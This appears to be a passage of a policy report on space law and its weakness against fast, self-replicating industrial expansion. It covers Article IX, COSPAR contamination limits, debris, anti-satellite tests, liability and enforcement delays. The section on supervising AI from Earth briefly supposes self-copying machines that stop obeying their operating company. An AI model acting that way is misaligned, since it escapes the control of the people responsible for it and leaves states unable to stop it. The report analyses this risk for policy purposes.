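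Operators can also keep their rights to orbits and frequencies indefinitely. The FCC's new rules give licences a standard term of twenty years, but operators can replace satellites as they wear out, and the FCC has granted most applications for renewal. Such a right lapses when its holder is weak or loses interest, so the fixed term would do little to limit a strong holder that wanted to keep it.

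Unlike first-come rules, reserved positions in geostationary orbit let a country keep its place however long it takes to build a satellite. Planners could extend this to other places that they can count or measure, such as lunar ridges or shares of the dawn-dusk band, but they would have to do it before those places filled up. The ITU's members agreed on their first such plan in 1977, when far fewer satellites were in the way, and even then it covered only some of the frequencies.

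## Rules against contamination and debris

Contamination by microbes and the buildup of space debris are the two kinds of irreversible harm that existing space law is meant to prevent. Scientists and engineers wrote most of the rules, long before anyone worried about AI-driven expansion. The rules are based on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, and an American experiment with copper needles in orbit prompted part of that article.

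### Copper needles and Article IX

In May 1963 an American military project called West Ford released hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit, about 3,600 kilometres up. Each was less than two centimetres long and thinner than a hair. They formed a belt that reflected radio signals, so that American forces could still communicate if an enemy cut the undersea cables. Astronomers had objected for years, fearing the belt would interfere with their telescopes. Critics also complained that one country had decided on its own to alter an environment that everyone used.

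The needles did little harm. Their designers chose an orbit where the pressure of sunlight would push them down into the atmosphere, and most were gone within about three years, although a few dozen clumps are still in orbit. But the dispute raised the question of who should have a say before such an experiment, and Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* traces the consultation clause in Article IX to that dispute.

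A 1962 Soviet draft declaration would have let a country take measures that might hinder others in space "only after prior discussion and agreement", giving every affected country a veto. The Outer Space Treaty kept only the requirement for discussion.

Article IX, reprinted in the American Branch of the International Law Association's *Article IX* (2023), requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating celestial bodies and to avoid damaging the Earth's environment with extraterrestrial material. It also requires due regard and prior consultation, and lets a state request consultation about another state's plans.

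The treaty defines none of the key terms, and the state that plans an activity decides for itself whether it has reason to expect harm. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power stations in orbit, concludes that the duty to consult is firm but gives nobody a veto. If a state refused to consult, the others could turn to the UN Charter's procedures for settling disputes.

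No state seems ever to have formally requested consultation under Article IX, although several have had grounds to do so. China did not consult anyone before it blew up a satellite in 2007. When the United States shot down one of its own failing spy satellites the next year, it told other governments in advance, but officials said the operation did not meet the standard that would require consultation. In December 2021 China complained to the UN Secretary-General that Starlink satellites had twice forced its space station to move, but it relied on Article V, which concerns dangers to astronauts.

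A request would probably have achieved little in any of these cases, because it leads to a meeting with no deadline and no duty to change the plan. A state that complains about another state's experiment also makes it easier for others to complain about its own.

States have also applied the rest of the article narrowly, according to *Beyond Planetary Protection*, which treats it as a possible foundation for an environmental law of space. Williamson (2010) argues in *A Pragmatic Approach to the "Harmful Contamination" Concept* that harmful contamination should cover more than microbes. Even a broad reading would fit asteroid mining badly, because taking an asteroid apart does not contaminate it in any ordinary sense.

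### Planetary protection

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, has set numerical limits for what Article IX calls "harmful contamination". It maintains the main policy on planetary protection, meaning rules against carrying life between Earth and other celestial bodies. COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary standard without legal force that guides states in complying with the treaty. The policy is meant to protect the search for life elsewhere, and to protect Earth from anything a spacecraft might bring back. It is not meant to protect Martian microbes for their own sake or to keep Mars in good condition for later settlers.

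A panel of scientists and space agency staff, including members from the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe, drafts the policy. COSPAR's bureau then approves it. The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and type.

| Category | Typical missions | What COSPAR asks for |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io or some asteroids | Brief documents, and care over where rocket stages end up |
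| II | Any mission to the Moon, Venus, comets or the giant planets | Fuller documents, and for lunar landers a list of certain materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Assembly in a cleanroom and a low chance of crashing |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Limits on the microbes aboard |
| V | Anything that returns samples to the Earth or Moon | From no extra measures to strict containment |

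COSPAR limits the number of spores on spacecraft bound for Mars. It counts as a spore any microbe that survives fifteen minutes at 80 °C and then grows in a laboratory dish within three days. Engineers count only these hardy microbes, as a proxy for all the others. An ordinary lander may carry up to 500,000 spores in total, including at most 300,000 on its surfaces, where the average may not exceed 300 per square metre.

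If the lander is looking for living things, or enters a region where microbes from Earth might grow, the surface limit drops to 30 spores. Engineers can apply that limit to the whole lander or only to the parts that touch the samples or the region. Operators of orbiters can either meet the limits for an ordinary lander or show that the chance of the orbiter hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first twenty years and at most 5% in the thirty years after that.

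The rules for icy worlds are new in the 2026 policy. An icy world is a round body with an outer shell made mostly of water ice, such as Jupiter's moon Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus, both of which have oceans underneath. COSPAR assumes that any place beneath the ice warmer than −28 °C could support life from Earth. The team behind an orbiter or lander must show that the mission's chance of introducing a living organism into such a place is below one in 10,000 over a thousand years.

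A mission to an icy world starts in the stricter categories, and its team must justify a looser one. The European orbiter JUICE qualified for Category II because scientists calculated that material from a crash on Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for microbes to grow. COSPAR doubts that anyone could make the same case for Europa or Enceladus, where water may lie close to the surface.

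For Mars, these protections expire fifty years after a spacecraft's launch, and for icy worlds they expire a thousand years after the start of this century. COSPAR chose these periods to keep places in their native state for a first round of biological exploration. Microbes that survived on Mars for fifty years would presumably go on surviving, so the Mars rule does not require anyone to prevent contamination permanently.

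Crewed missions will test the rule sooner. A human body holds tens of trillions of microbes, and COSPAR concedes that a crew on the surface could not do everything inside closed systems. It says the goals should not be relaxed for human missions, but it sets no spore limit for them, so the numerical limits would stop applying when settlement began. It asks for robots to examine a site before people enter it, for quarantine, and for one crew member to be responsible for planetary protection.

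COSPAR is strictest about samples from places that might harbour life. If the container might have leaked and nobody can sterilise the contents, the spacecraft must not return to the Earth or the Moon, even if that means losing the entire mission.

Space agencies put these rules into practice. According to *Planetary Protection*, the European Space Agency (ESA) has a policy that follows COSPAR's, and treats it as a way to meet its member states' obligations under Article IX. ESA (2023) training material shows how the policy feeds into a European engineering standard, and the standard into requirements for each project, which an authority inside the agency must approve. A company on its own mission answers to the government that licenses it, and that government decides how far to apply COSPAR's limits. COSPAR asks for plans before launch and reports afterwards, but it cannot inspect a spacecraft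 or punish anyone.

### Tardigrades on the Moon

On 11 April 2019 Beresheet, a lander from the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon. It carried a small archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that wants to store copies of human knowledge around the solar system. That August the group's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also held a few thousand dried tardigrades, which he had not told SpaceIL about. Tardigrades are microscopic animals that can survive for years without water.

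The tardigrades could not have multiplied on the Moon, which has no liquid water, and they probably died on impact. Researchers at the University of Kent later fired frozen tardigrades from a gun into sand, and none survived at speeds much above 900 metres a second. They concluded that the crash would have produced higher pressures than tardigrades can survive.

Nobody faced a penalty. COSPAR's policy put the Moon in Category II, which sets no limit on microbes, so SpaceIL could have carried the tardigrades openly. Supervision failed because nobody had declared the cargo to Israel, which was responsible for the mission under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, or to the United States, which had licensed the launch.

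The rules adopted since then would probably not have required Beresheet to list its tardigrades either. In 2020 NASA relaxed its own requirements for most of the Moon. Since COSPAR divided its lunar category in 2021, landers that go near the poles or into permanently dark craters have had to list organic materials above one kilogram, including any in secondary payloads. Elsewhere, landers have to list only volatile organic material and what their engines and other systems leave behind. Beresheet came down far from the poles, and its tardigrades weighed much less than a kilogram.

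No one has found any damage from the incident. But a private group put living things on another world without telling any government, and the public learned of it only because the person responsible chose to disclose it.

### How debris builds up

Debris has been accumulating in orbit since 1957. Operators abandon satellites and rocket stages, some of these break up, and the pieces can hit other objects. ESA (2026) counts 661 confirmed break-ups by the end of 2025. In the past ten years, propulsion failures such as exploding fuel tanks caused 43% of break-ups, and collisions of all kinds caused less than 7%. Twenty sources account for 73% of all tracked pieces, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

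Whether the harm from orbital debris is reversible depends mainly on altitude. Traces of air extend hundreds of kilometres up and slow everything that passes through them. Fragments below about 400 kilometres typically fall back within months or years, according to Orbital Radar, a website that tracks satellites. At 800 kilometres they can stay up for a century or more, and above 1,000 kilometres for a thousand years.

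In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler described how collisions between objects in orbit can create fragments that cause more collisions. Above a certain density, the amount of debris would grow even if nobody added to it. This process, called Kessler syndrome, would unfold over decades or centuries.

ESA has simulated the next 200 years in low orbit, running each scenario a hundred times. Even if nobody launched anything again, debris would probably keep accumulating, because objects already in orbit would hit one another. If launches, explosions and disposal continue on present trends, collisions increase exponentially, and the agency's risk index ends up at four times the level ESA treats as sustainable. That level is a judgement call based on launch traffic in 2014, before large constellations, and on good compliance with the disposal rules.

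Dead satellites and spent rocket stages, which nobody can steer, account for 96% of the risk that ESA measures today. Stopping launches would therefore no longer reverse the damage. Someone would have to remove the largest objects, which is possible in principle but expensive, and the owner of a dead rocket stage gains little by paying to remove it.

### Disposal rules

Engineers began coordinating on debris well before diplomats did. In 1993 the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe and Japan set up the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which nine more agencies have since joined. Its 2002 guidelines became the basis for most later rules. In them, the committee asks operators to avoid releasing debris, prevent explosions and collisions, and clear the most crowded orbits after a mission ends, within 25 years for low orbit.

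COPUOS adopted its own debris guidelines in 2007 but left out the 25-year limit. The FCC has since cut the limit to five years for the networks it licenses, according to Advanced Television's *ESA*, and it can fine operators who break its rules. ESA adopted the five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. It also requires that a dead spacecraft have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre before it falls from orbit.

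How well operators comply depends heavily on which orbits they choose. Among satellites under a tonne that finished work since 2020, between 86% and 99%, depending on size, were in orbits low enough to come down unaided within 25 years. Among larger satellites, only 57% were due to come down within that time.

Satellites that needed a manoeuvre to meet the limit did much worse. Over the past decade, the share that operators moved in time varied between 5% and 85% for the 25-year limit, and between 5% and 65% for the five-year limit. Both shares are rising, partly because of operators of large constellations. The share of rocket stages that operators bring down under control has also grown, from 10% to over 65% in a decade.

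The usual target is to dispose of 90% of satellites successfully, and ESA thinks this will soon have to be close to 100% because of the number of satellites involved. If SpaceX launched its million data-centre satellites and disposed of 90% of them, 100,000 dead ones would remain, about six times the number of satellites in orbit today, unless they flew low enough to fall out of orbit on their own.

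Geostationary orbit has no air to drag old satellites down, so operators push them a few hundred kilometres higher. Between 70% and 90% of satellites reach a suitable disposal orbit. This keeps a valuable orbit clear but leaves the debris in a less useful one.

### Anti-satellite tests

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles launched from Earth. The table gives the approximate altitude of the main tests, the number of pieces of debris large enough to track, and how many of these were still in orbit in late 2022.

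| Test | Altitude | Tracked pieces | In orbit, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | 0 |
| China, 2007 | 865 km | 3,530 | 2,763 |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | 175 | 0 |
| India, 2019 | 300 km | 400 | 11 |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | more than 1,500 | 1,225 |

The altitude of an anti-satellite test matters more than the number of pieces it creates. India's test left about 3% of its fragments in orbit after three and a half years, while China's left 78% after nearly sixteen, according to the counts in SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground*. The Secure World Foundation expects the Chinese debris to stay in orbit for decades (*Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, 2024). Pieces too small to track are far more numerous. U.S. Space Command estimated that the Russian test would produce hundreds of thousands of them (*Russian Direct-Ascent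 Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021).

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all such testing by the four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. That is at least 1,200 fewer than in late 2022. Most of the pieces that have fallen since then probably came from the Russian test, which took place at a much lower altitude than the Chinese one.

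In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. By October 2023, 37 states had made the same pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on other states to do the same in its resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). Its voting record shows 155 states in favour, nine against and nine abstaining. Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so three of the four countries that have carried out such tests did not support the resolution.

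At least one pledge treats irreversibility as a reason in itself not to test anti-satellite weapons. *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns of "widespread and irreversible impacts on the space environment". Lithuania has no such missiles, so it gave up no existing capability by making the pledge.

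The United States also gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that countries do not need such tests to know that their weapons work, because a satellite follows a predictable path and is easier to hit than a missile. A country can practise on missile targets or in simulations. The United States kept its anti-satellite weapon, and its pledge does not cover attacks in wartime or weapons already in orbit.

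Critics at the UN similarly call the focus on tests too narrow, because it leaves countries free to develop, deploy and use the weapons. The Federation still favours a ban on tests that create debris, and suggests extending it to weapons in orbit. It also criticises the United States for mentioning Chinese and Russian tests in its pledge but not its own. A wider agreement would be hard to reach, because the missiles that can hit satellites are nearly the same as those that defend against nuclear attack.

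The pledge's narrow scope probably helped it spread. Countries give up one discrete act, which others can see and attribute within hours. A promise not to seek dominance in space would be far more valuable, but nobody would know how to verify it.

### Could debris stop launches?

Debris might also affect lock-in more directly, by making low orbit so dangerous that rockets could not get through it. Whoever had already established an industry beyond Earth would then face no new competitors. Fin Moorhouse examines this possibility in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note that comes with a warning about its methods and conclusions.

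He uses a simple model in which a rocket flies straight through a shell of evenly spread debris between 250 and 1,250 kilometres up. The expected number of fatal collisions is

E = nσvT,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed at which rocket and fragments meet, and T is the time the rocket spends in the shell. The chance of losing the rocket is 1 − e^(−E), which is almost the same as E when E is small.

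Moorhouse estimates the danger to rockets from the rate at which debris hits satellites now. He assumes that a satellite with a cross-section of one square metre suffers a fatal hit about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that crosses the shell in 500 seconds is therefore 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is one lost launch in two million. The risk is tiny because the rocket is exposed for only about eight minutes, while satellites stay in orbit for years.

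He then supposes a severe cascade, with much more mass in orbit and fragments that have broken up further, and makes the danger 500,000 times greater. The expected number of fatal collisions per launch is then 0.25, which gives each rocket a 78% chance of getting through. One successful launch would take about 1.28 rockets on average, so the cost would rise by 28%. The losses would be serious, particularly if the rockets carried people or expensive payloads, but it would still be possible to leave Earth. Satellites would fare much worse, because at a rate of about a hundred fatal hits a year each, a typical one would last less than four days.

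The figure of 500,000 is very uncertain. Moorhouse gives a range of 5,000 to 5 million and picks a number towards the pessimistic end. At 5,000, a cascade would destroy one launch in 400, and at 5 million it would destroy about eleven in twelve. He does not count better shielding or clean-up, which would both help, and small debris also falls out of orbit over time. He concludes that an accidental cascade would be unlikely to make space inaccessible, and that blocking departure from Earth is hard.

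This weakens the idea that a first mover could easily stop others from following it. The outlook for satellites is less reassuring. Moorhouse thinks a debris cascade is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring the disposal rules and nobody develops much better ways of avoiding or removing debris. The worst losses, in his view, would be the satellites that detect missile launches and check compliance with arms control agreements. Any agreement to limit expansion into space would probably depend on some of the same satellites.

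### Limits on each launch

Unlike the Outer Space Treaty's rule on liability, the rules on microbes and debris apply before launch. Engineers clean a Mars lander before it leaves, and satellite operators plan how to dispose of their satellites before launching them. Scientists and engineers also set the numerical limits, which makes the rules easier to revise. COSPAR finished its new rules for icy worlds a few months before COPUOS failed to agree on its own report. This was possible partly because COSPAR's policy is not binding, so no government had to worry much about the result.

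Voluntary rules work best when the people who follow them also benefit. Scientists sterilise a lander because they want to be sure that any life it finds is Martian. A company that litters the orbit it uses endangers its own satellites, but the disposal figures show that this motive often fails once the company has finished with that orbit. A state or company that expanded quickly through the solar system would have even less reason to follow such rules, because most of the harm would fall on those who came later.

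COSPAR assesses how likely a mission is to spoil the search for life. Nobody has to show that their plans could be reversed. Mercury is in Category I because studying it would reveal little about life, so under COSPAR's rules a company that intended to dismantle the planet for a Dyson swarm would only have to submit brief documents and take some care with its rocket stages.

The limits also apply to each mission separately, with no cap on the total. A hundred landers could take 50 million spores to Mars without any of them breaking the limits. This matters even more for machines that copy themselves. A government could inspect the first machine before launch, but rules that apply at launch would not cover copies built beyond Earth.

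COSPAR's approach to icy worlds is a better model. It assumes that a mission could cause permanent harm and requires the team to show that the chance is below one in 10,000. The team for Ganymede could work out how fast ice moves, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a new settlement will fix who holds power for the next thousand years, so the same limit would mean very little for settlements.

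Low orbits protect against debris in a different way, because satellites there fall unless they are actively kept up. A satellite at 400 kilometres comes down even if its owner goes bankrupt, loses contact with it or ignores the rules. Regulators could require every satellite to fly in such orbits. But a self-copying factory on an asteroid would stay there without any effort, and no natural process would bring it back.

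## Enforcement and the speed of the law

Suppose a company has permission to run ten mining machines on an asteroid, and a year after landing, the machines start building copies of themselves. Other governments could object under an agreement that limits growth, if one exists by then, or argue that shutting everyone else out is appropriation under the Outer Space Treaty. Either way, they have to notice the copies, work out which state is responsible for them, and persuade that state to act, and the number of machines keeps doubling in the meantime.

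### Who answers for the company

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space even when a company carries them out, so a company that breaks the treaty puts its government in breach. This differs from the usual rule on Earth, where a state generally answers for its own officials and much less for its citizens' private business. Article VI therefore gives governments their own reason to make companies comply, and other states can always take their complaints to the government responsible.

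Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define supervision or specify which state is appropriate. For the mining company, it could be the country where the company is registered, the country where its engineers work, or the country that launched its machines. If these are three different countries, each has an excuse to leave supervision to the others.

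Registration helps other states find out whom to complain to. The UN Registration Convention requires the launching state to keep a registry and to send the Secretary-General each object's date and place of launch, basic orbit and "general function". The state must do this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The function of the company's machines would be something like "asteroid mining", which would still be accurate after they began to copy themselves. The duty also covers only launched objects, and a machine built by other machines from asteroid metal has arguably never been launched. The register might therefore still list ten machines after their number had grown to ten million.

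Other states could use their right under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty to inspect the machines. But very few states can reach an asteroid, and the trip is long. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe took 27 months to reach the asteroid Bennu. The article also doesn't mention software, which inspectors would have to examine to learn whether the machines were going to stop.

If the responsible state denied everything, its critics would probably have no court to go to. The Outer Space Treaty has no article on settling disputes, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. The United States, Russia and China, the states most able to expand quickly into space, do not accept its jurisdiction in general, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council.

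### Liability and Cosmos 954

Compensation is the only remedy that the treaties set out in detail. Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972 make a state liable if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The state owes compensation for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, regardless of fault. It owes compensation for damage to another state's spacecraft only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopaedia entry, notes that Article VII is not explicitly linked to Article VI. One state might therefore be responsible for a company's conduct while another is liable for the damage.

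The Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. A state that reached the asteroids after a company had taken the best ones would have suffered none of these. Because of the ban on appropriation, the state never owned the asteroids, so the company could not have damaged its property.

A claim starts in diplomatic channels. If the two states have not settled within a year, either can demand a Claims Commission of three people, one from each side and a chair. Choosing the chair can take six months if the two sides disagree, and the commission then has a year to decide, though it can extend that deadline. The whole procedure takes about two and a half years. The decision binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

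The Convention seems to have produced only one formal claim in more than fifty years. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet ambassador said that any pollution would be insignificant. Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, nearly all of it radioactive, and some pieces were radioactive enough to kill. In its statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that Moscow gave no warning and took months to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

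The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 for only the extra costs the accident caused, without interest. According to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the *McGill Law Journal*, Canada submitted the claim in March 1979, and talks did not begin for almost a year. After three rounds, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost, without expressly admitting liability. The two countries never set up a Claims Commission.

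This was about as easy as a claim could be. The debris fell on land, so Canada did not have to prove fault. Some of it had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted it was theirs. The damage was also mostly reversible, since crews could collect the pieces. Canada still took more than three years to recover half of what it claimed.

### What the fines bought

National regulators can act faster, because a company under their jurisdiction cannot refuse to appear. The best-known case is the penalty against Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a presentation to COPUOS, describes this penalty and two others. The fourth penalty in the table comes from the FAA, which licenses American launches (FAA, 2024).

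| Company | What it did, or allegedly did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm, 2018 | Launched and operated four satellites without a licence | $900,000 |
| L3Harris, 2019 | Transmitted 324 times on a frequency it had no permission to use | $100,000 |
| Dish, 2023 | Left a dead satellite in too low a disposal orbit | $150,000 |
| SpaceX, 2024 | Departed from its licence requirements in two launches | $633,009 (proposed) |

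The FCC had refused Swarm a licence because it doubted that the American tracking network could routinely detect such small satellites, according to Gizmodo's *FCC Fines Swarm Technologies $900,000*. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian government rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). It later admitted the violation and accepted a five-year compliance plan. By the time of the settlement, the FCC had authorised the launch of three more Swarm satellites.

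In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, FCC commissioner O'Rielly (2018) doubted that the fine would deter anyone and thought that the bad press would do more. He also disclosed that his colleagues had rejected the penalty staff first negotiated because they wanted a higher one. Bad press deters a start-up that needs investors and future licences, but it would have much less effect on a company that was about to stop needing either.

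The FCC's first fine over space debris was against Dish, a satellite television company. Dish had promised to raise its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above the geostationary ring at the end of its life. In February 2022, three months before the planned move, it found that the satellite had hardly any fuel left, and it could raise it only 122 kilometres above the ring. FCC (2023) called the settlement a breakthrough. The settlement may well make other operators monitor their fuel more carefully, but EchoStar-7 is still where Dish left it, and the FCC told COPUOS that moving it isn't currently practicable.

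Fines for breaking a launch licence are unusual, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. The fine the FAA proposed for SpaceX was roughly 1% of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch. SpaceX argued that it had told the agency about its changes beforehand and nobody had stopped it.

### Launch licences

Regulators have much more power before a launch than after it. A government can refuse a launch with very little expense or effort, and without any other country's agreement, while the machine is still on Earth. Rockets are also hard to hide, and few places can launch one. Of the controls now in force, the launch licence is the most likely to stop a self-copying machine from reaching an asteroid, but it could still fail for several reasons.

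A company refused permission in one country can seek it in another, as Swarm's launch from India showed. Under the Liability Convention, India would have been liable for any damage those satellites did. It therefore had good reason to check with American authorities, but evidently didn't check well enough.

The licensing state may also want the company to succeed, especially if it depends on the company's rockets. American policy in 2026 has been to approve launches faster. In July the FAA proposed cutting back environmental reviews (Howell (2026), *The US government wants to bypass environmental laws for commercial launches*), and the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules with a more streamlined set (Bennet (2026), *FCC Overhauls Space and Earth Station Licensing Rules*). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* presents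 further proposals as a way to "supercharge American space dominance". President Trump has signed a policy meant to enable 1,000 American launches a year, according to *Trump signs new national space policy*. That is about six times as many as SpaceX made in 2025. A government with that goal will be reluctant to refuse a launch on the grounds that the payload might give its own country too large a lead.

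In the United States, the FAA licenses the launch and the FCC licenses the radio transmitter, but no agency has clear authority over what a mining machine does once it arrives. Several Congresses and administrations have tried and failed to agree on a system for authorising such missions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

The Commerce Department is now filling part of the gap with a certificate for novel missions. Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process* lists in-space manufacturing and lunar operations among the activities it may cover. Officials would do a light review of national security, foreign policy, international obligations and safety, presume approval, and usually decide within 120 days. The scheme is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification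 Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions*, 2026). Under the department's own proposal, the FAA and FCC could accept the certificate in place of parts of their own reviews (Office of Space Commerce, 2026). The Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot in November (*Space Commerce Certification*).

A voluntary certificate is better than nothing. The check on international obligations would give officials a legal reason to reject a self-copying factory if a treaty banned one, but no treaty currently does.

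The most serious weakness in enforcement appears after the first landing. Ten machines that copy themselves become about ten million after twenty doublings, and only the first ten passed through a launch site. The state can still fine the company's directors or seize its offices, but only while the company needs something on Earth.

### Supervising an AI from Earth

"Continuing supervision" made sense in 1967, when spacecraft followed commands from the ground. Machines now make many of their own decisions. NASA's Perseverance rover does 88% of its driving on Mars autonomously, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans a 2027 mission that would receive no commands from the ground after separating from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

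Distance is probably not an important obstacle to supervision here, though it is the most obvious one. Radio signals take about 17 minutes to reach an asteroid near the Earth's orbit on the far side of the Sun, and the answer takes another 17. A machine that is about to hit something can't wait that long and has to decide for itself. But a delay of half an hour matters little for an order to stop building copies, because an industry that doubles every month grows by about 0.05% in that time.

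The number of machines is a much bigger difficulty. If the ten machines doubled every month, there would be about 168 million after two years. A regulator that spent one hour a year checking each machine would need more than 80,000 full-time staff, and twice as many a month later. If the machines doubled every year instead, one person could check all forty in a week. The regulator could let AI systems do the checking if it had better reasons to trust them than to trust the machines.

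The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that opaque AI weakens fault-based liability, under which a state pays for damage in space only if someone was at fault. Even the people who built a neural network may not know why it acted as it did, so a victim may be unable to trace a collision to anyone's negligence. The operator can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what a system that learns would do. Opacity also makes supervision difficult, and the firm adds that a state that cannot meaningfully supervise an AI is less able to prevent such accidents.

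This liability gap may be smaller than it looks. The Convention does not define fault, and a claimant could argue that launching a system nobody can supervise is itself careless. The dispute would then be about a decision that people made on Earth and probably documented. For damage on the ground, the launching state pays regardless of fault. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention fault either, so a state whose company's AI broke the treaty could hardly defend itself by saying that it did not expect the AI's behavior.

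The problem is harder if the machines stop obeying the company. The company's government would still be responsible and could still pay compensation, but it might be no more able than anyone else to stop the machines.

### What others could see

Other states would see the launch. They could probably follow the rocket's upper stage for a while, and they would know roughly where it was going. After that, whether they could still see the operation would depend on its size, its distance, and the position of the Sun.

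Telescopes find asteroids by the sunlight they reflect or the heat they give off. Solar collectors have to absorb sunlight, and they turn most of it into heat, so a square kilometre of them would be roughly as bright in the infrared as an ordinary asteroid a little over a kilometre across. Astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids of that size. At about four kilograms per square metre, the figure in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a square kilometre of collectors would weigh 4,000 tonnes. An industry of that size would have to double 56 more times to use up a mass equal to Mercury's, which would take more than four and a half years even if it doubled every month.

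That is good news for anyone who wants to enforce a limit, but the company would have several ways to lose the advantage for them:

- It could work on a large asteroid. Beside Eros, a square kilometre of collectors would add less than 1% to the total light, and the brightness of Eros changes much more than that as it turns.
- It could spread the collectors out. Ten thousand panels of 100 square metres each, millions of kilometres apart, would be ten thousand objects too faint to notice.
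- It could choose an asteroid on the far side of the Sun. Telescopes on the ground rarely look within about 45 degrees of the Sun, because the sky there is too bright. An asteroid on a circular orbit 10% wider than the Earth's stays inside that zone for about three and a half years at a time, which is long enough for 42 monthly doublings.

A telescope elsewhere in the solar system could cover the blind spot, and it would cost little compared with almost anything else in this field. But no telescope could reveal what the collectors were for, because any asteroid mine needs power, and in its first years a company that planned to take everything would look the same as one that planned to sell some metal.

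### How much an industry grows while lawyers work

All these delays can go into one formula. If an industry doubles every d months and the law takes T months to respond, the industry grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(T/d).

The table applies it to delays that have happened or that the treaties allow. One column covers the world economy at its present growth rate, for comparison.

| Delay | Length | Economy today | Industry doubling yearly | Industry doubling monthly |
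|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the US pledge on anti-satellite tests to the UN resolution | 8 months | 2% growth | 1.6 times | 256 times |
| Notice to leave the Outer Space Treaty | 12 months | 2% growth | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| Full Claims Commission procedure | 30 months | 6% growth | 5.7 times | 1.1 billion times |
| Cosmos 954, from crash to settlement | 38 months | 8% growth | 9 times | 275 billion times |
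| COPUOS talks on space resources | 6 years | 15% growth | 64 times | 4.7 × 10²¹ times |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 years | 35% growth | 8,192 times | 9.1 × 10⁴⁶ times |

The last two monthly figures could never happen, because the industry would run out of material first.

The economy column shows why slow procedures have been tolerable. When the economy grows by 15% during a six-year negotiation, the parties and the issue they are negotiating change little. Slow procedures would work badly if the economy doubled every year and hardly at all if it doubled every month.

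Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state withdraw one year after giving notice, and the rescue, liability and registration agreements contain the same clause. The year gives other governments time to persuade the state to stay, or to prepare for its departure. Suppose a state with a working industry gives notice because it wants to claim an asteroid as territory. It still may not make the claim for twelve months, but no rule limits how much it builds in that time. When it becomes free to claim the asteroid, its industry will be twice as large if it doubles every year, and 4,096 times as large if it doubles every month.

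A treaty that did limit growth would have a different problem if it copied Article XVI. A rival that gave notice a month after the leader could not start to grow until a month after the leader did. In the simple model of two equal owners, that head start would give the leader two-thirds of the material if both doubled every month. Every party would therefore want to give notice as soon as any other did, and one departure could end the treaty.

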